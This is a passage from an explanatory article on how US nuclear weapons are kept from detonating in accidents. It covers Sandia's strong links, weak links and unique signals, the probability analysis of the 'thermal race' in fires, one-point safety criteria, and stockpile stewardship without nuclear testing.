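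Spray's group displayed its damaged hardware in what Weaver calls a "burned board room", where Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials could see it. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Stevens's history, some defence officials took a briefing on this evidence as an attack on their management of the stockpile and responded angrily.

In 1972, the findings also undermined the Army's estimate of the probability of accidental detonation for the Safeguard antiballistic missile system. When the Army presented the figure, Walske asked whether it was supportable. Stevens recalls that nobody else answered, so he explained that the estimate might hold in normal environments but that Sandia's experiments showed the hardware would be unpredictable in an accident. The Army's computer program came from a former Sandia reliability analyst whose old group had dealt only with normal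 environments.

Walske ordered a new assessment. Jack Hickman of Sandia used the data from Spray's group and found that a single electrical fault could set off launch functions in the system's Sprint missile. Engineers corrected this and other faults but could not fix some unpredictable behaviour in time, so new rules kept the warhead disconnected until crews were about to lower the missile into its silo.

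### From "how often?" to "how?"

Sandia's engineers learned from the experiments that they did not know how the parts they relied on would fail, so any failure rate they assigned was a guess. Project HOTPOINT and the list of possible accidents had shown that there was no hope of learning how every part behaves in every accident. Stevens's department therefore stopped asking how a weapon would behave in a fire and asked only whether it would behave as its designers had predicted.

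That question is easier to answer because the designer can choose what to predict. A designer who relies on a few simple parts, each with a well-understood physical property, needs to show only that those parts fail safely, however the rest of the weapon behaves. The 1972 working paper therefore aimed to reduce how much of the weapon matters for safety, and so the need to define accidents precisely. Experiments are also more informative about physical properties than about tiny probabilities. Three thousand successful tests provide little evidence about a probability of one in a million, but one charred board disproved the assumption that insulation would keep insulating in a fire.

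Stevens wanted a safety argument that others could try to break. The designers would put the safety hardware on a table, state how each part would behave, and invite sceptics to challenge them. This does not fully solve the statistical problem. A few dozen samples may establish the temperature at which a material melts, but they cannot rule out the factory using the wrong material in one part in a million. Stevens thought the public had to accept that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

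## Keeping energy out: barriers, strong links and the unique signal

Spray's group had shown that burned circuits could connect in ways nobody predicted, so Sandia's engineers stopped relying on a weapon's ordinary wiring to keep it safe. They proposed putting the few parts that can start a nuclear detonation behind a barrier and letting energy through only after specific, deliberate signals. This became the core of Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), which has three principles. Isolation means that the barrier keeps energy away from those parts. Incompatibility means that the signals that open a path through the barrier are unlike anything an accident produces. Inoperability means that in an accident severe enough to destroy the barrier, a weak link, which is a part the weapon can't work without, fails first.

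### The exclusion region

Engineers call the space behind the barrier the exclusion region. In the 1972 working paper from Sandia Laboratories, this region contained the detonators and the firing set, which stores electrical energy and releases it into the detonators. The weapon's power sources and its cables to the aircraft were outside. Every conductor entering the region passed through a safety device that interrupted it, so the weapon would stay safe even if arming signals reached the barrier too early. A charred circuit board outside might send power along an unexpected path, but that power would still have to cross the barrier to reach the firing set or detonators.

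Plummer and Greenwood define the barrier as one that blocks every form of energy at levels that could cause a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Electricity is the main concern, and Weaver describes the barriers as complete Faraday cages, conducting enclosures that keep outside electric fields and currents from reaching the interior. The barrier must also block heat and mechanical impact if they could set off the sequence.

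Donnell writes that some energy leaks through any barrier, so designers have to decide how much leakage they can allow. They do this by choosing arming and firing signals that do not match the electricity normally found in an aircraft or released in common accidents. A small leak of ordinary current then cannot act as a firing pulse, and the barrier only has to keep leakage below the level that could. Engineers can also check such a limit by measurement, which they could not do for zero leakage.

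A perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but unusable, so the barrier has small openings, each covered by a strong link. Until it operates, the strong link is part of the barrier and must survive an accident as well as the rest of the barrier does. It must open only for the right signal.

### Why the 28-volt switch was not good enough

The ready/safe switch on older bombs was vulnerable because its motor ran on 28-volt direct current, the same supply that runs through much of an aircraft's wiring. Any fault that connected a live wire to the motor therefore had the same effect as an order from the crew. A sturdier switch would not have helped, because the switch was working as its designers intended. Weaver adds that a crew member could also turn the switch by bumping the control or by playing with it when bored. According to slides Donnell presented in 2011, 25 of these switches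 operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981.

Environmental sensors are harder to trigger by mistake because a loose wire cannot produce the acceleration or air pressure they detect, but an accident like the one at Goldsboro can. The 1972 working paper acknowledged that a tumbling weapon might also imitate the acceleration of a launch.

Accidents release a lot of energy, but they rarely produce a long, specific message. Sandia's engineers therefore required such a message, called the unique signal, in addition to energy. Donnell calls this information incompatibility, to distinguish it from choosing an unusual form of electrical energy for arming and firing.

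### An authorised arming, from the outside in

The 1972 paper described a control in the aircraft that a crew member would turn by hand to start the sequence. Turning it would wind a spring, and when the crew member let go, the spring would unwind and generate a train of electrical pulses. The pulses could not exist until someone had wound the spring, so a short circuit in the aircraft's wiring could not release them.

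The pulses travel through the aircraft to the first strong link, which engineers call the intent strong link. Plummer and Greenwood describe four elements that all strong links share:

- The drivers, which are solenoids or small motors, turn electrical pulses into motion.
- The discriminator checks the order of the motions.
- The energy control element opens the path into the exclusion region.
- The monitor reports the state of the device.

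The drivers are no harder to operate than the old ready/safe motor. The safety comes from the discriminator, a mechanism between the drivers and the path.

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares the discriminator to a maze. Each step has two possible directions, and each pulse, or "event", selects one depending on whether it is type A or type B. A correct event moves the mechanism forward one position, where it waits for the next event, and a wrong one locks it in its safe state. The maze has no way back, so most strong links allow only one attempt. Electrical noise that counts as neither A nor B has no effect.

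When the last event arrives, the intent strong link opens its path. The weapon still cannot detonate, because a second one, the trajectory strong link, blocks the way. It needs a different pattern, which comes from a subsystem that senses the weapon's flight. A missile warhead, for example, should leave and re-enter the atmosphere in a predictable way. If the flight is as expected, the subsystem sends the pattern and the second strong link opens. Energy can then reach the firing set, and the fuze can trigger it.

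Each strong link covers situations that the other cannot recognise:

| Situation | Intent strong link | Trajectory strong link |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft breaks up and a bomb falls, nobody having armed it | Blocks | May open, because the fall resembles an attack |
| Crew sends the intent pattern but never releases the bomb | Opens | Blocks |
| Fire on the ground, nobody having armed the weapon | Blocks | Blocks |
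| Ordered attack | Opens | Opens |

The first Goldsboro bomb belongs in the top row. A trajectory strong link might well have operated as the bomb fell, but an intent strong link would have kept blocking energy unless the aircraft had happened to generate the link's pattern as it broke up.

Some weapons give a flight sensor little to detect. According to the 1972 paper, a demolition charge sits still when soldiers use it, just as it does in storage, so its safety has to depend entirely on human intent. An artillery shell, by contrast, goes through a shock and spin that almost nothing else reproduces. A cruise missile dropped from an aircraft accelerates gently, and the paper described designing a sensor for it as a technical challenge.

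### Why one wrong event locks the device

A strong link locks at the first wrong event. If it ignored wrong events instead, an accident that kept producing pulses would eventually supply the right ones in the right order. If a damaged circuit produced A and B at random, half of such accidents would lock the device at the first event and three quarters by the second, with an average of two events before it locked.

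This protection weakens the "always" side of the always/never problem, because a lightning strike that sends one wrong pulse can leave the weapon useless until somebody resets it. The safety criteria allow this in an abnormal environment.

Some delivery systems must be able to reverse the arming after a crew has committed to it, so engineers built strong links that a third kind of event can reset, even after a lock-up. An accident could then cause repeated attempts, and Spray and Cooper acknowledge that such a device can only delay an accidental opening. To calculate how unlikely each attempt must be to succeed, they assumed that an electrical fault goes unnoticed for 30 days and produces attempts as fast as the mechanism allows. If each attempt took one second (an invented figure), there would be about 2.6 million of them, so each would have to be 2.6 million times less likely to succeed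 than in a device that locks for good. The pattern for a resettable strong link is therefore much longer.

### How likely is an accident to produce the pattern?

The layout of the cables, the choice of materials and the aircraft's software all make some outputs of a damaged system more likely than others, so Spray and Cooper reject treating an accident as a series of coin flips. Nobody can work out these tendencies for an entire weapon and aircraft. Spray and Cooper call them "unknown and unknowable", but say this does not make them random.

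They illustrate the danger with a pattern that no designer should use, 23 As followed by one B. If A and B are equally likely, the chance that 24 events come out in this order is

*(1/2)²⁴ ≈ 6 in 100 million.*

But a damaged circuit might produce As far more often than Bs. If 23 out of every 24 events are As, the chance becomes

*(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 1 in 64.*

The pattern is the same, but it is now about 260,000 times more likely.

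The designer cannot control the bias of an accident but can choose the pattern. If a pattern has twelve As and twelve Bs, and *p* is the chance of an A, the probability of the whole pattern is *p*¹² × (1 − *p*)¹². Without bias, *p* is one half and the probability is again 6 in 100 million. Any bias lowers it. The circuit that produced the bad pattern one time in 64 would produce a balanced one about twice in 10¹⁷ attempts. The analyst no longer has to assume that accidents behave like coin flips, because coin flips are the worst case.

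Equal numbers of A and B events are not enough, because an accident can also produce a regular pattern. A live wire swinging back and forth between two others would generate A, B, A, B almost perfectly, and 24 such events would include twelve of each. Spray and Cooper therefore also require the four possible pairs (AA, AB, BA and BB) to appear equally often, or as nearly as possible. By their formula, the worst-case probability of an accident generating a particular 24-event pattern that is balanced in both ways is about one in eight million. That figure applies to any accident in which the chance of each event depends at most on the one before it.

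Each event in an accident could also depend on more of the events before it, and the mathematics gives no such guarantee for that case, so further rules come from engineering experience. A good pattern has no long runs of the same event, since natural processes tend to continue once they start. It does not repeat itself or read the same backwards. The two patterns in a weapon should also have little in common, so that an accident that produced one by chance would be no closer to producing the other. A computer search of the nearly 17 million possible patterns of 24 events leaves hundreds that meet the numerical rules, and the remaining checks reduce these to tens.

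Spray and Cooper warn against treating the calculated probability as the true one, because real threats may be worse than those they modelled. They therefore leave a margin. The pattern only has to be much less likely to occur by chance than the strong link's hardware is to fail, and the target failure probability for each strong link is roughly one in a thousand. They consider the pattern long enough to tolerate unrecognised weaknesses that make a chance match 100 to 1,000 times more likely, though they say that its length rests partly on judgement. This claim is far more modest than those based on the fault trees of the 1960s, because it assigns a tiny probability only to a sequence that engineers chose so that they could analyse it.

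Later work concentrated on the mathematics. In *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, Cooper supplemented the 1992 report with methods for assessing how well a unique signal resists accidental arming. In the 2003 *Unique Signal mathematical analysis task group FY03 status report*, Cooper and Johnston described the approach as mathematically assured but listed many unsolved problems in assessing departures from the ideal. They settled one of these, finding minimal risk that two simple patterns, which an accident could easily generate, would combine event by event into a real unique signal.

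### Keeping the pattern out of the wiring

All these calculations assume an accident must generate the pattern one event at a time. If a computer in the aircraft held the whole pattern in its memory, a single fault could send it, and the odds of one in eight million would no longer apply.

Spray and Cooper therefore set conditions for everything between the crew's control and the strong link. Only one event may be in transit at a time, no component may store any part of the pattern, and every event must be handled the same way wherever it falls in the sequence. They compare this to a telephone system. If a caller hands over a complete message, the system might deliver it to the wrong place or rearrange its parts. If the caller makes a separate call for each symbol, the system never has a complete message to misdeliver. To check a design, they ask which components would have to change if the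 weapon used a different pattern. Any such component contains information about the pattern.

If these conditions hold, only the crew's input device and the strong link must respond predictably in an accident, and engineers do not have to predict how the wires and computers along the route behave. A real pattern sent during a training exercise might remain stored in the equipment and reach a live weapon later, so crews should practise with a different, deliberately simple sequence.

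The strong link contains its pattern, typically in the shape of the steel teeth in its discriminator, much as a lock contains the shape of its key. Designers instead exclude from the weapon anything that could send the pattern. Weaver describes this as a general rule, but the Department of Defense handbook applies it only to the intent strong link, whose pattern a human must enter. The pattern for the trajectory strong link is often stored in the flight-sensing subsystem. For that strong link, the calculation covers stray signals but not an accident that makes the sensor send the stored pattern, so engineers must also show that the sensor will not respond to the wrong conditions.

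### Locks against accidents and locks against people

The handbook describes a strong link as a combination lock, which makes it easy to confuse with a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a weapon without a secret code from higher command. A permissive action link guards against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally acting without permission.

Spray and Cooper note that the unique signal's pattern is usually fixed and unclassified. The signal guards against accidents such as fires, so its pattern must be unlikely to occur by chance but does not need to be secret. A secret code, by contrast, must be hard for a person to find out, and somebody must be able to change it if it leaks. A string of identical digits could serve as a secret code until somebody guessed it, but it would make a very poor unique signal, since a stuck circuit might produce it.

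A strong link checks that somebody deliberately sent the arming signal, but not that this person had the right to send it. A permissive action link checks the sender's authority, and its code does not need to differ from the output of a burning circuit. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee panel noted that a measure taken for safety, security or control affects the other two, and reported that only selected warheads had use controls.

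### From a working paper to the stockpile

Spray and Cooper trace the unique signal to work that began at Sandia in the early 1970s, with important early contributions from Spray, Wally Crammond and Jay Grear. A working paper from August 1972 set out the main ideas of isolation, strong links and signals of human intent. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the B61-5 bomb became the first weapon with ENDS in 1977, and all of Sandia's later designs used it.

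The date of the first strong links is less clear. Sandia Lab News (2013) puts their design in the 1960s, but Plummer and Greenwood, writing in 1998, date the first generation to about 25 years earlier. These sources may define strong links differently, since the 1972 paper said that it drew partly on techniques from existing weapons.

First-generation strong links opened and closed electrical contacts, so a stray piece of metal bridging the gap could complete the circuit. The 1972 paper had already suggested that the safety device could instead keep a necessary part out of the circuit, such as part of a transformer, so that a short circuit across the device would not bypass it.

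The second generation, from the early 1980s, put this idea to use. In the magnetic strong link, the two halves of a transformer cannot pass energy until the mechanism moves pieces of magnetic material between them. Lawrence Livermore developed a detonator strong link, which keeps a small explosive pellet out of line with the detonator and the main explosive. While the pellet is out of line, the detonator cannot set off the main explosive, even if an accident has torn the firing set away from the rest of the weapon. The new designs also had fewer parts, which lowered their cost and made them more likely to work when needed.

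Adoption was slow. According to Weaver, almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed some alteration to meet ENDS in full, and neither the Defense Department nor the laboratories were keen to pay for it. By the House panel's count, 52 per cent of the stockpile had ENDS in 1990. Eight years later, Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons still had no strong links that used a unique signal, partly because their firing systems had no room for them. Modern requirements call for two independent strong links in each firing set, according to the 2020 handbook.

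The end of the Cold War also stopped new weapon design in the early 1990s. Weaver reports that when engineers began to modernise the W76 submarine warhead in the mid-2000s, they had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices. The Kansas City plant had built 1,000 strong links for that warhead by 2013. Workers assembled the parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

Strong links have remained mechanical through all these changes, which Plummer and Greenwood attribute to the devices' "predictable and deterministic nature". An engineer can inspect and measure a steel tooth and work out what will happen when it meets the wrong pulse.

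## Failing safe in a fire: weak links

A strong link can block stray signals as long as its mechanism survives, but a long enough fire will weaken any strong link and the barrier around it. The third ENDS principle, inoperability, requires the accident to destroy a weak link before that happens, so that the weapon can no longer work.

Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, give a capacitor as an example of a weak link. The weapon needs the electrical charge stored in the capacitor to detonate. In a fire the capacitor melts and can no longer hold a charge, so the weapon is a dud even if the strong links later fail. They remark that "weak link failure" is an oxymoron, because a weak link does its safety job by failing.

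A weak link must be a part that is essential to every way the weapon could detonate, and it must stay broken after it cools. Engineers once relied on soldered joints to melt and break the circuit, but these were poor weak links because burned circuits could reconnect.

Early weapons were inoperable until somebody inserted the capsule. A sealed-pit weapon is operable until an accident becomes severe enough for a weak link to disable it.

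### Why a melting point

Donnell requires a weak link to fail because of the "first principles of physics and chemistry", meaning properties such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. He calls an outcome "predictable" only if knowledge and experience show that it is certain to happen, and that knowledge has to concern attributes that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify.

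A melting point meets this standard much better than a circuit's behaviour does. It depends on the material and hardly at all on how the accident happened, so a part that reaches the temperature melts whether the burning fuel came from an aircraft or a truck. Engineers can measure it on a modest number of samples. A sensor that detects a fire and a circuit that disables the weapon would both need power and would have to work while burning. Donnell asks for passive safety features, and a melting part needs no power or command.

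Sandia bases its definition of assured safety on this. Energy that could set off the weapon must stay isolated from the parts needed for detonation "until after the weapon becomes irreversibly inoperable". The definition specifies only an order of events, not a fire temperature, drop height or other condition. The weapon is safe if isolation lasts through the whole accident, or if a weak link fails before isolation does. Donnell says that such a design is safe in any accident, including one its designers never thought of. That is true only if the order of failure holds in every accident, which somebody has to show.

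### From a downed power line to a fire

Wolfgang illustrates the principle with an imaginary warhead that has an ordinary internal safety switch, two strong links and a weak link, which he draws as an ice cream bar. To fire the weapon, a signal has to pass all three switches while the ice cream bar is still intact.

In Wolfgang's first accident scenario, a vehicle carrying the warhead crashes and brings down a power line. He assumes that the crash damages the internal switch and that current gets past it. The weak link is intact because nothing has heated it, so the weapon could still work. The two strong links therefore have to keep the energy out. He gives each a failure probability of at most one in a thousand, so the probability that both fail is at most one in a million if they fail independently.

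Wolfgang then adds a fuel fire. As the strong links heat up, their failure probabilities rise from one in a thousand to unknown values, so multiplying them no longer means anything. But by then the weak link has already failed. He calls this the "thermal race" and asks which would melt first in a fire, an ice cream bar or a steel combination lock.

| Stage of the accident | Strong links | Weak link | What prevents a detonation |
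|---|---|---|---|
| Power line down, no fire yet | Hold | Intact | Isolation |
| Early in the fire | Hold | Failed | Isolation and inoperability |
| Late in the fire | May have failed | Failed | Inoperability |
| Race lost | Failed | Intact | Nothing that engineers can count on |

The weapon should never reach the state in the last row. Even if it did, it would detonate only if the right kind of energy also reached the right place. Helton and his co-authors therefore refer to the probability of "loss of assured safety", which is higher than the probability of a detonation. Nobody can say how much higher, because that would require predicting how burned circuits behave, which ENDS is designed to make unnecessary.

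### The race as a probability

Parts of the same type do not all fail at the same temperature, because manufacturing varies slightly. The 2004 report assumes that each link fails as soon as it reaches its own failure temperature. A thermal model of the fire gives each link's temperature over time. Combining this with the variation in failure temperatures gives the range of times at which each link might fail. Statisticians call this a competing risks problem because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

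To find the chance that the strong link fails first, divide the fire into short intervals. For each interval, multiply the chance that the strong link fails in it by the chance that the weak link is still working, then add up the results. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure*, give a general formula for any number of links. For one link of each kind it reduces to

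*P(race lost) = ∫ [1 − F_W(t)] f_S(t) dt*

Here *F_W(t)* is the probability that the weak link has failed by time *t*, and *f_S(t)* is the probability density of the strong link's failure time. The integral runs from the start of the fire to the end of the period under study. If the fire goes out before either link fails, the race is not lost, and the strong links still isolate the weapon, as they did with the power line.

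An older Sandia formula, by M. P. Bohn, summed over the weak link's possible failure times instead. Helton and colleagues showed in 2004 that it could underestimate the risk, because it left out cases in which the strong link fails during the period and the weak link does not.

With several links of each kind, the analysis must define what counts as losing the race. If one failed weak link is enough to disable the weapon, and energy has to get past every strong link, the race is lost only when all the strong links fail before any weak link. The 2013 report checks its calculations by giving every link identical properties, so that every order of failure is equally likely. With two links of each kind, the probability of losing is one in six. If one strong link failing before any weak link counted as a loss, the probability would be one in two.

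### An example with invented figures

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that in a certain fire the weak link fails after 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the strong link fails after 25 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Suppose also that the two times are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

The average gap is 15 minutes. Its standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 minutes, so the strong link fails before the weak link only if the gap falls at least 6.7 standard deviations below its average. The probability of that is about 10⁻¹¹. The table shows what happens if the strong link is less consistent or fails sooner.

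| Weak link fails (minutes) | Strong link fails (minutes) | Chance of losing the race |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 1 | 25 ± 2 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10 ± 1 | 20 ± 2 | 1 in 260,000 |
| 10 ± 1 | 25 ± 4 | 1 in 7,300 |

Adding two minutes to the spread of the strong link's failure time makes it about 14 million times more likely to fail before the weak link, even though the average gap between the two failures is still 15 minutes. With that wider spread, a design that seemed far safer than the one-in-a-million limit far exceeds it.

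Telling these cases apart with confidence would take a lot of testing, and no realistic amount would confirm the first figure. In the first case, the most likely way to lose the race is for both links to fail at around 13 minutes, with the weak link three standard deviations late and the strong link six standard deviations early. A strong link fails that early about once in a billion times. If engineers burned thirty strong links, the earliest would typically fail about two standard deviations ahead of the average, so they would have to assume that the bell curve holds for earlier failures.

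Other assumptions fit the same thirty results. If both curves end at three standard deviations, because no part can vary by more, the chance of losing is zero in all three rows. If one strong link in 10,000 has a manufacturing defect that makes it fail as early as the weak link, the chance of losing is at least one in 20,000, and thirty tests would miss the defect 99.7 per cent of the time. Donnell's answer to such defects is to control them at the source, by verifying materials and manufacturing processes and by sampling weapons from the stockpile.

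Helton and colleagues also warn about these tails in the 2013 report. Bell curves extend to infinity in both directions, so they include physically impossible values. They write that they have seen this cause serious errors in analyses used for important decisions.

### What drives the answer

The 2004 report contains a more realistic example, also invented, in which the strong link heats up faster than the weak link but can withstand a much higher temperature. The probability that the strong link fails first is about 1.5 in 100,000. A run of 10,000 random simulations produced no such failures, and a run of 100,000 produced four, more than twice the expected number. Rare failures are hard to find by trial even on a computer, so the answer had to come from the integral.

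That calculation takes every input as known. Helton and his co-authors then analysed a system with two links of each kind, treating sixteen inputs as uncertain, including heating rates and failure temperatures. The resulting probability varied by many orders of magnitude, up to nearly one in a thousand, and had about a 10 per cent chance of being above one in a million. The spread in the strong links' failure temperature alone accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the probability. How much faster a strong link heated than its weak link also mattered a good deal.

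So engineers most need to know how much the strong links vary, which they can learn only by destroying strong links. When experts can offer only rough ranges, a single probability overstates what is known. The 2004 report therefore also uses evidence theory, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each probability. *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems*, by Brooks, Darby and Helton, applies it to the gaps in time and temperature between one weak link and two strong links.

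In *Margins Associated with Loss of Assured Safety for Systems*, Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2018) analyse the gap itself, defined as the time at which the strong links fail minus the time at which the weak links fail. If the gap is negative, the strong links have failed first and assured safety is lost. The approach is part of a wider effort by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons, to state margins and uncertainties for the whole stockpile. For weak links, stating a margin seems more defensible than stating a probability, because tests and thermal models can support a claim that the gap is around fifteen minutes but not a claim that the chance of the strong links failing first is 10⁻¹¹.

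### Uneven heating, crushing and other hard cases

In most fires the failure times of the strong and weak links are correlated, because a hotter fire makes both fail sooner. The 2013 report illustrates this with a hundred hypothetical sets of fire conditions for two strong links and one weak link. The weak link failed later under some conditions than the strong links did under others. When the links' failure temperatures did not vary at random within a fire, though, the weak link failed before the strong links in all hundred cases. Combining failure times from different fires would therefore have produced losses of safety that could not happen. When the failure temperatures did vary somewhat at random, at least a few of the hundred cases had a real chance of a loss.

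A fire on one side of the weapon weakens this protection, since the strong link may heat quickly while the weak link stays cool. Donnell therefore illustrates the race between the links with a "worst case directional fire". Suppose that, in the invented example, a one-sided fire delays the weak link's failure to 14 minutes and brings the strong link's forward to 18, with the original spreads of 1 and 2 minutes. The chance that the strong link fails first is then about one in 27. If only one fire in a thousand were like this, the overall chance would be about one in 27,000, and the 10⁻¹¹ chance for an even fire would barely affect it. Donnell notes that the most severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous. A huge fire all around the weapon may destroy the weak link within minutes, while a smaller one beside it may not.

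Links can also fail for different reasons. The 2013 report covers links that melt and links that burst under pressure. The bursting pressure falls as the metal heats and weakens. The report also cites earlier work on links that fail only some time after reaching their failure temperature. Such a delay in the weak link reduces the margin.

Crushing is harder to deal with, since a weak link that melts does nothing in a crash without a fire. Donnell defines weak links as failing in "specific" abnormal environments, so each one covers only certain kinds of accident. A weak link for crushing would have to break under a smaller load than the barrier can bear, so its tensile strength would matter instead of its melting point. It is probably harder to guarantee that this weak link fails before the barrier, because heat spreads through a weapon over time, but a blow may hit the barrier and miss the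 weak link. If no weak link fails, isolation has to last through the whole accident, as it did with the power line.

The order of events matters too. If a crash damages the strong links before the fire starts, a margin measured on undamaged parts no longer applies. The calculation can allow for this only if somebody has thought to model it.

Weak links protect only against detonation through the weapon's firing system. A fire or an impact could also set off the high explosive directly, and protection against that has to come from the design of the explosive and the nuclear core.

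## One-point safety: a limit built into the nuclear design

Strong links and weak links don't protect against a crash or fire that sets off the high explosive directly. A weapon therefore also has to be one-point safe, meaning that detonating its explosive at any single point has almost no chance of producing a nuclear yield.

### The 1968 criterion

Walske set the limit in April 1968, about three weeks after his letter on premature detonation. If the high explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The weapon must meet this limit through its nuclear design alone, without a "nuclear safing device", a separate mechanism that prevents a nuclear explosion until somebody removes or releases it. The House Armed Services Committee panel reprinted the limit in 1990.

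The previous requirement, from 1963, limited the nuclear yield to the same four pounds if the explosive went off by any means other than the normal arming and firing signals. It gave no probability, but people generally took it to mean one in a million. Stevens recounts an argument from that period about a weapon that fell short. A detonation at one particular point had about a one in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear yield. But if the chance of an accident setting off the explosive at exactly that point was also one in 1,000, the product was one in a million. The second number was a guess about how accidents happen. Stevens considers the argument a good example of a basic weakness in such calculations, which is that people tend to lose track of the errors in each number they multiply.

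The 1968 wording rules out this argument because it assumes a detonation has started and applies to every starting point, including the worst one, however unlikely an accident is to strike there. The new wording is looser in another respect, because it covers only detonations that start at a single point, while the 1963 requirement covered every accidental detonation of the explosive.

The ban on safing devices followed a dispute about them. After the Palomares crash in 1966, an Air Force advisory committee under the physicist Edward Teller recommended considering a mechanical safing device for nuclear weapons, and Livermore proposed one that December. Jack Howard of Sandia, who had just finished a term as chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Teller in March 1967. He believed the Livermore proposal would mix safety with use control, and he urged careful thought before doing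 that.

A 1967 dispute over Project Gasbuggy, a plan to release natural gas in New Mexico with an underground nuclear explosion, showed the difficulty of relying on mechanical safing. The project's nuclear device was not one-point safe, and Livermore wanted to undo the mechanical safing at the surface before lowering the device. Bob Reed, Sandia's member of the safety study group, objected, and the project had to wait for changes that let crews do this underground. Livermore's test director petitioned unsuccessfully to have Reed removed from safety study groups. Mechanical safing protects a device only until someone releases the mechanism, whereas protection from the nuclear design lasts for the weapon's whole life.

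### One calculation instead of several barriers

Unlike the firing system, one-point safety has no second barrier. Designers have to predict from the physics of the explosion whether the core would produce a significant nuclear yield if the explosive detonated. Their one-in-a-million figure therefore reflects their confidence in a single prediction, allowing for calculation errors and small differences between weapons.

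This makes the claim sensitive to an error in the calculation. If the errors follow a bell curve, designers need the predicted result to be about 4.75 standard deviations inside the limit to claim one in a million. If the true standard deviation is twice their estimate, the margin is only about 2.4 standard deviations and the chance of exceeding the limit is about one in 115. Two independent barriers, each supposedly good to one in 1,000, also give one in a million. If designers make the same mistake about one of them, its chance of failing rises to about one in 16, but the other barrier still holds, and the chance of both failing is about one in 16,000. The same mistake therefore leaves the design that relies on a single calculation about 140 times more likely to fail than the one with two barriers.

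A physical prediction has the advantage that experiments can check it. Engineers can set off a weapon's explosive at one point, measure the nuclear yield, and compare it with the predicted yield. A yield far below four pounds that agrees with the calculation supports the whole method, while a single yield far above the prediction can disprove it. When a strong link passes a test, by contrast, engineers learn only that it did not fail that time.

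*One-point safe criterion*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, identifies the Pascal-A test of 1957 as the first one-point safety test of a complete bomb. The yield was equivalent to 55 tons of TNT, roughly 30,000 times the later limit. During the moratorium on nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, Los Alamos continued to study one-point safety without full nuclear tests, using a few dozen hydronuclear experiments designed to keep any nuclear yield tiny.

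Accidents have also provided some evidence. The high explosive detonated in two of the bombs at Palomares and in the four at Thule, with no nuclear yield. By the zero-failure formula, six detonations without a yield support only an upper bound of about 39 per cent on the probability of a yield. The accidents determined where the explosive went off in each bomb, so the six detonations may not have included the worst case.

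### The findings of 1990

For the first two decades of the criterion, the computer models behind it were two-dimensional. These models had to assume some symmetry in the explosion, which an accidental explosion may not have. From about 1987, supercomputers at least a hundred times more powerful let designers run more realistic three-dimensional calculations.

In December 1990 the House panel, chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, reported that the new results showed the older models were inadequate and "in some cases misleading". For some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than designers had estimated. The panel discussed particular weapons only in a classified section.

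By then the government had modified some of its nuclear artillery shells to remove what the panel called a serious safety concern, and the panel praised the speed of the repair. The public part of the report does not state what was wrong with the shells or whether the new calculations had revealed the problem.

The calculation had improved, but these warheads and the criterion had not changed. This sort of mistake is hard to notice because every warhead assessed with the same kind of model may share it. The panel observed that even the three-dimensional models needed "gross approximations". It therefore wanted the country to keep two fully independent and competing nuclear design teams that would check warheads with both simulations and experiments. Rival teams can catch each other's mistakes, though they are less likely to catch an approximation that both use.

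The panel also questioned the rule against safing devices. It asked the weapons laboratories to study designs that would keep a hardened plutonium capsule apart from the explosive until somebody armed the weapon, or divide the explosive into two parts that could not detonate separately. It thought the gain in safety might well matter more than any extra weight or loss of reliability, and recommended re-examining the requirement that one-point safety be inherent. The capsule design would have brought back, in mechanised form, the separation that protected the weapons of the 1940s.

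### Confidence without nuclear tests

The United States held its last nuclear explosive test in September 1992. That autumn Congress suspended testing for nine months but permitted up to 15 more tests before a ban in 1996, mostly to check safety improvements. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and held none of these tests. He accepted that more tests could improve safety somewhat, but judged the existing weapons safe and thought that testing would encourage other countries to test.

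The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it. The government interprets the treaty as banning even hydronuclear experiments. In a 1995 study that Drell also chaired, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had concluded that such experiments could at best reconfirm one-point safety and that the arsenal did not need this, then or in the foreseeable future.

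The laboratories now rely on stockpile stewardship. Scientists take weapons out of the stockpile each year and inspect them for ageing and defects. They run three-dimensional simulations and check them against the records of more than 1,000 past American tests. They also carry out experiments without a nuclear explosion, including subcritical ones, which combine chemical explosive with plutonium but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year the directors of the three laboratories advise the government whether they see a need to resume nuclear testing.

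The laboratories judge this evidence by comparing margins with uncertainties, as in the analyses of weak links. For one-point safety, the margin is the difference between the predicted nuclear yield and the four-pound limit. The uncertainty covers what the scientists do not know about the materials, the manufacturing and the simulation itself. They are confident if the margin is several times larger than the uncertainty. If the two are close, they have to learn more or change the weapon. The assumptions are easier to see in this method than in a bare figure of one in a million, but it still depends on listing every important source of uncertainty. Before 1987, designers would probably not have listed simulating in two dimensions as a serious one.

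The method works best for weapons that differ little from designs the laboratories tested before 1992. As parts age and factories replace them, scientists have to argue that each change is too small to matter. This argument is harder to make for new designs.

### The debate about resuming tests

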